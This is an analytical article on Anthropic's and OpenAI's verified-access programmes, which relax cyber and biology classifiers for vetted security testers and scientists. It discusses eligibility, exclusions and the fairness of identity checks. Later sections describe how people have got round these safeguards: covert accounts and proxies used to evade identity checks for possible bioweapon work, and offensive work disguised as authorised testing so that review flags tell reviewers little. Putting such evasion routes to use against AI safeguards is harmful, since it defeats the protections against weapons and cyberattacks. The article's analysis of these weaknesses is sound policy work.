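| Security controls | Multi-factor login; software keys replaced every seven days | Also phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | Also single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
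| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of high demand | None |

Every applicant has to prove who they are. An individual needs a physical government photo ID, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Defense Access, the applicant then describes the security work and accepts the terms.

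Red Team Access requires much more evidence. A penetration testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent CVE credit, which means the public catalogue of software flaws credits the firm with finding one. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent test report, contract or client reference.

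Before giving verified access to a company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses, Anthropic requires evidence that the company runs a serious security programme. This can be an outside audit certificate or a scheme that has been paying for bug reports for at least 12 months. The company must also confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation is evidence of permission, which classifiers usually lack. But it is a general confirmation, and Anthropic doesn't ask for the approval of each test, so a tester could still go beyond what was approved.

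The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. Applicants must show that they have permission to test critical systems, and they must explain which tasks Red Team Access doesn't allow. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, because Anthropic thinks Defense Access suits most grid operators. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) adds that existing Glasswing members will move into the top tier.

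Some activities remain off limits in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- attacks that overload a service to make it unavailable
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request that states a malicious purpose.

The programme changes only the cyber filters. A malware analyst whose file happens to contain the name of a toxin can still set off the biology classifier.

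Members normally have to let Anthropic store their conversations so that it can check them for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal work. This is a sensible exception for a bank that Anthropic knows well, but it gives Anthropic less text to check from some of the most sensitive users.

Approved users can also lose access through routine account changes. On Anthropic's developer platform, each administrator counts towards the limit of 75 or 25 users, and exceeding the limit cuts off every workspace in the programme. A company with 74 testers and one administrator would fill all 75 Red Team places, so making an office manager a second administrator would cut off all the testers until somebody removed a user.

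Approved users get both a looser filter and a better model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model scored 76.3 percent on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, while Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6 percent. On a test of rediscovering known flaws, the scores were 89.6 and 81.3 percent. The looser filter probably matters more than the better model to someone whose requests the filter used to block entirely.

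### Anthropic's programme for life scientists

The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic established with the US government, gives vetted biologists access to Mythos 5.2. While the company was still setting it up, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that biologists and chemists outside the program would have to keep using Opus. The same announcement offered researchers in any field up to $50,000 in credits per project, which make Claude cheaper to use but don't loosen its filters.

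The 30-day retention rule for Mythos applies here too. The exception for customers who already have zero data retention covers members of the cyber programme, so a drug company that won't let anyone store its unpublished molecules might have to wait for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

The gain from Mythos itself is smaller in at least one kind of biology. On Anthropic's test of designing proteins that attach to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6 percent. A protein designer would get most of the benefit from using Opus without interruption. The small gap also makes it riskier to give unverified scientists an unfiltered Opus, since a model that is nearly as good as Mythos at designing medicines may be nearly as good at designing something harmful.

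### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, and set aside $10 million in credits for defensive work. The programme later became part of OpenAI Daybreak. In June 2026, OpenAI described three levels of access:

- The ordinary GPT-5.5, with standard safeguards, for writing secure code, reviewing it and fixing flaws.
- GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, for verified defenders who analyse malware or check whether a reported flaw is real.
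- GPT-5.5-Cyber, for authorised attacks such as penetration tests, with stronger verification and controls on the account.

The models have changed since then, and Anthropic's benchmark table for Mythos 5.2 includes a GPT-6 Cyber. The division between defensive and offensive work is much like the one between Anthropic's lower two tiers.

Both individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI may ask about their security work and the account they plan to use, and may ask for evidence of their identity and trustworthiness. It also considers the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which could favour a maintainer of software used by millions over a small firm that only wants to protect itself. A large contract doesn't guarantee access to the most permissive model.

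For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a scheme in which selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company can apply through their account representative. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and intended use before letting its models give them more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and monitors for abuse. It acknowledges that its ordinary safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

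| | Who is eligible | Evidence | Monitoring | Grounds for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber | Individuals on paid plans for the lowest tier; organisations for all three | Identity or business check; proof of professional testing for the higher tiers | Data retention by default, with human review of flags | Policy violations, or serving customers without approval |
| Anthropic, life sciences | Vetted life scientists and organisations | Vetting under a programme set up with the US government | 30-day retention by default | Violations of the Usage Policy |
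| OpenAI, cyber | Individuals and organisations | Identity and trust checks; description of the work; more for offensive work | Account-level controls; no zero data retention by default | Frequent requests for harmful help; use must also stay within the approved scope |
| OpenAI, life sciences | Selected institutions with service agreements | Biosafety and security controls; intended use | Close monitoring for abuse | Violations of the usage policies |

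### Who is left out?

People on Claude's free plan can't join the cyber programme, so a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project has to buy a subscription first. On Pro, the cheapest paid plan, they also have to buy extra usage credits to use Mythos.

Individuals can get only Defense Access, which covers checking whether a flaw is real but not developing exploits. Bug bounty hunters, who earn money by reporting flaws to companies, often have to do some of both, because many companies want a demonstration before they pay. Anthropic specifically invites bug bounty hunters to apply, so it presumably allows simple demonstrations, but it's hard to say where checking a flaw ends and writing an exploit begins.

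Students, who most need to practise, have the least chance of getting a model that will help them. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes eligible individual researchers as having a record of reported vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own instructions don't set that condition, but they do ask applicants to describe their security work, and a beginner may have none. A university can apply as an organisation, but for Red Team Access it would have to present a testing team with a lead and professional evidence, and a class of second-year students practising on laboratory machines isn't such a team.

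Small firms don't always need certificates to apply. A consultant who works alone can't provide two certified testers, but one recent CVE credit in the firm's name is enough. A new firm with no credit, no accreditation and less than a year of trading probably has to settle for Defense Access. Because the proof has to be in the firm's own name, this could happen even to a firm of very experienced people who have just left a large employer.

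Some people can't show the right documents. A refugee, or somebody whose passport is with an embassy for a visa, may have no physical ID to photograph. Others don't want to give an AI company a picture of their face. Anthropic says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough to support a claim. That is reasonable because anybody can write one, but it leaves people with informal careers little evidence to offer.

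Customers of outside security firms face a different restriction. By default, a firm approved by Anthropic can use its access only on its own systems. To work for customers, it needs separate approval for each service. Its staff must operate the model and review the results, and the customer can't prompt the model or read its raw output. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week. A firm that serves customers without approval risks losing its place in the programme.

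OpenAI allows approved users to test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission. But it limits the programme to internal work and forbids extending it to customers. A consultant could therefore be unsure whether an ordinary client test is allowed, and would be wise to ask OpenAI before starting.

In biology, OpenAI's condition excludes small laboratories without a service agreement, however careful they are. Their staff can still use ordinary ChatGPT with its usual filters.

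Verification is also the wrong remedy for many people who complain about false positives. Anthropic says programmers don't need the cyber programme to review code or fix known problems, so if a classifier wrongly stops them, the classifier needs to be improved.

### How long does it take, and how many get in?

Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access would be quick enough for most people. Red Team Access is slower. Even if Anthropic met its two-week target, a customer who uses Claude through a cloud provider would wait about five more business days for Mythos, or three weeks in all. A penetration test can begin and end in that time. Applicants for the higher tiers get a lower tier while they wait, if they qualify for it.

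Applicants whom Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. No applicant can correct an application after sending it. Claude and the developer platform count as separate organisations, so a firm can easily apply from the wrong account and may then have to start again.

The help page gives target times but no numbers of applicants or approvals. The nearest figures are for Glasswing. If all of its roughly 200 organisations moved to Specialized Access and each filled its 25 places, about 5,000 people would have the least restricted version of Claude for cybersecurity. The approval rate for everybody else would be a better measure of whether verification works. Verification would be a minor inconvenience if the programme approved 90 percent of honest applicants in two days, but most of the problem would remain if it approved 20 percent.

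### Is it fair to ask for identification?

The checks resemble those banks make before opening an account, and have some of the same drawbacks. Honest customers have to do paperwork that a determined criminal can try to get around with a stolen or borrowed identity. Governments require banks to check their customers, and regulators can inspect how they do it. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, write most of their own rules and judge most applications themselves. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

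In *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use*, the anonymous commentator claudenews (2026) says verified access gives the company large but unavoidable discretion, because it becomes the judge of what counts as responsible research. The commentator also says customers accept surveillance in exchange for "safe access". That objection has some force for individuals in the programme, who must give up their anonymity and the privacy of their work. It is weaker for large firms, which can use zero data retention if they already have an exemption.

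The criticism is harsher in biology, where Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* argues that people who don't understand a specialised field should have no influence on special rules for it. It cites the claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI may replace some slow steps in drug testing as evidence that he lacks that understanding. Amodei could be too optimistic about drug testing and still be right about weapons, and Anthropic did consult outside experts when it revised its biology classifier. But the underlying concern is fair, because if Anthropic's reviewers misjudge an unusual but valuable project, the scientist can't appeal to an independent panel of biologists.

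In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026), a physician, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic blocked them voluntarily, but Gounder worries that no law would have required it to. Another company could have let them continue. Public rules could address this gap by specifying whom companies must check, and could also give rejected applicants a way to appeal. However, they would be slower to update than companies' own rules when a new model changes which categories are dangerous.

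The US government's part in Specialized Access means the decision isn't left entirely to a private company, but it complicates applications from outside the US. A European grid operator that wants to test its own control systems may have to explain them to a foreign government first. Some applicants will accept this, since Glasswing already has members in many countries, but others may have legal or political reasons to refuse.

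Defenders of verified access argue that the alternative is to block everyone or no one. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* supports this argument. It acknowledges that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to release Mythos's cyber abilities generally. claudenews also defends the paperwork, despite the complaint about surveillance, because without it anyone who could write a convincing application would get the same abilities.

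Claims Journal reports that Glasswing partners, who are vetted users, found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source code found 5,500 more by October. At least 33,000 of the total were critical or serious. These figures don't measure how many flaws were fixed. When it launched further help for defenders in October, Anthropic (2026) said it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Many Glasswing partners already had large security teams, so we can't infer from their results what a two-person firm would achieve.

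Besides giving everyone or no one access to a model, a developer can also give people the results of the model's work without letting them direct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model towards something harmful. In Claude Security, a business customer chooses some of its own code, Mythos scans it, and the customer gets a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't ask Mythos for an exploit. Since October, open-source projects have been able to get free regular scans through OSS Scanner.

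This helps many people who would never pass a check for Red Team Access or don't want to apply. A volunteer who maintains a popular program mostly wants to know what is wrong with it and how to fix it. This approach doesn't help penetration testers, whose clients pay for an attack. Biologists so far have nothing as simple. A programmer can review the patch that a scan returns, but a useful answer about a virus may itself be dangerous.

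Approved users are still sometimes blocked. Anthropic warns members that they may get refusals and classifier blocks even on work their tier allows. OpenAI says some safeguards remain after approval and asks users who hit an unexpected block to send the exact message, the time and a short description of the task. Some of these blocks have ordinary causes, such as an employee using the wrong workspace or an administrator forgetting to turn on access. Others are the same kind of classifier error that led people to apply.

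### When the wrong person gets in

A real identity and a real job don't prove good intentions. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports on the same cases that worried Gounder. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors*, some of the users had covert accounts, hid their locations with American proxy connections, and tried to get around identity checks. A strict check would make that kind of disguise harder, but it would do much less to stop a trained virologist who applied openly with a government laboratory's support, because every document would be genuine.

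Stolen accounts are a more common danger, and the limits on the number of users make them easier to manage. If each user had a 1 percent chance per year of having their login stolen, the yearly chance of at least one theft would be about 22 percent for a team of 25 and about 53 percent for a team of 75. At an organisation that gave 1,000 employees access, a theft would be almost certain.

Anthropic's security rules address the most common ways of stealing access. Phishing-resistant login, which usually relies on a physical key or a trusted device, won't work on a fake website, so a thief can't get in just by tricking somebody into typing a password. A thief who stole a software key that expires after seven days could use it for three and a half days on average, instead of months. From December 15, 2026, even Defense Access will require the stronger login and stop accepting long-lived keys.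 For many of these rules, however, applicants only have to attest that they comply, and a careless firm could sign the form without doing so.

If a thief or a dishonest member gets in, the looser filters should still stop ransomware or a request that mentions extortion. Anthropic also stores most members' conversations and can have a person review the flags. It can then withdraw the whole organisation's access.

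A criminal with Red Team Access can do nearly everything they need while appearing to do authorised work. A reviewer learns little from exploit flags when the member's job is to work on exploits. The rule that approved access is for internal use gives the reviewer something better to check, because a bank's red team has no obvious reason to attack a hospital in another country. But internal use also includes independent bug bounty work, which means testing other people's systems. For those members, the reviewer would have to find out whether the target had invited strangers to look for flaws, which an identity check made months earlier can't show.
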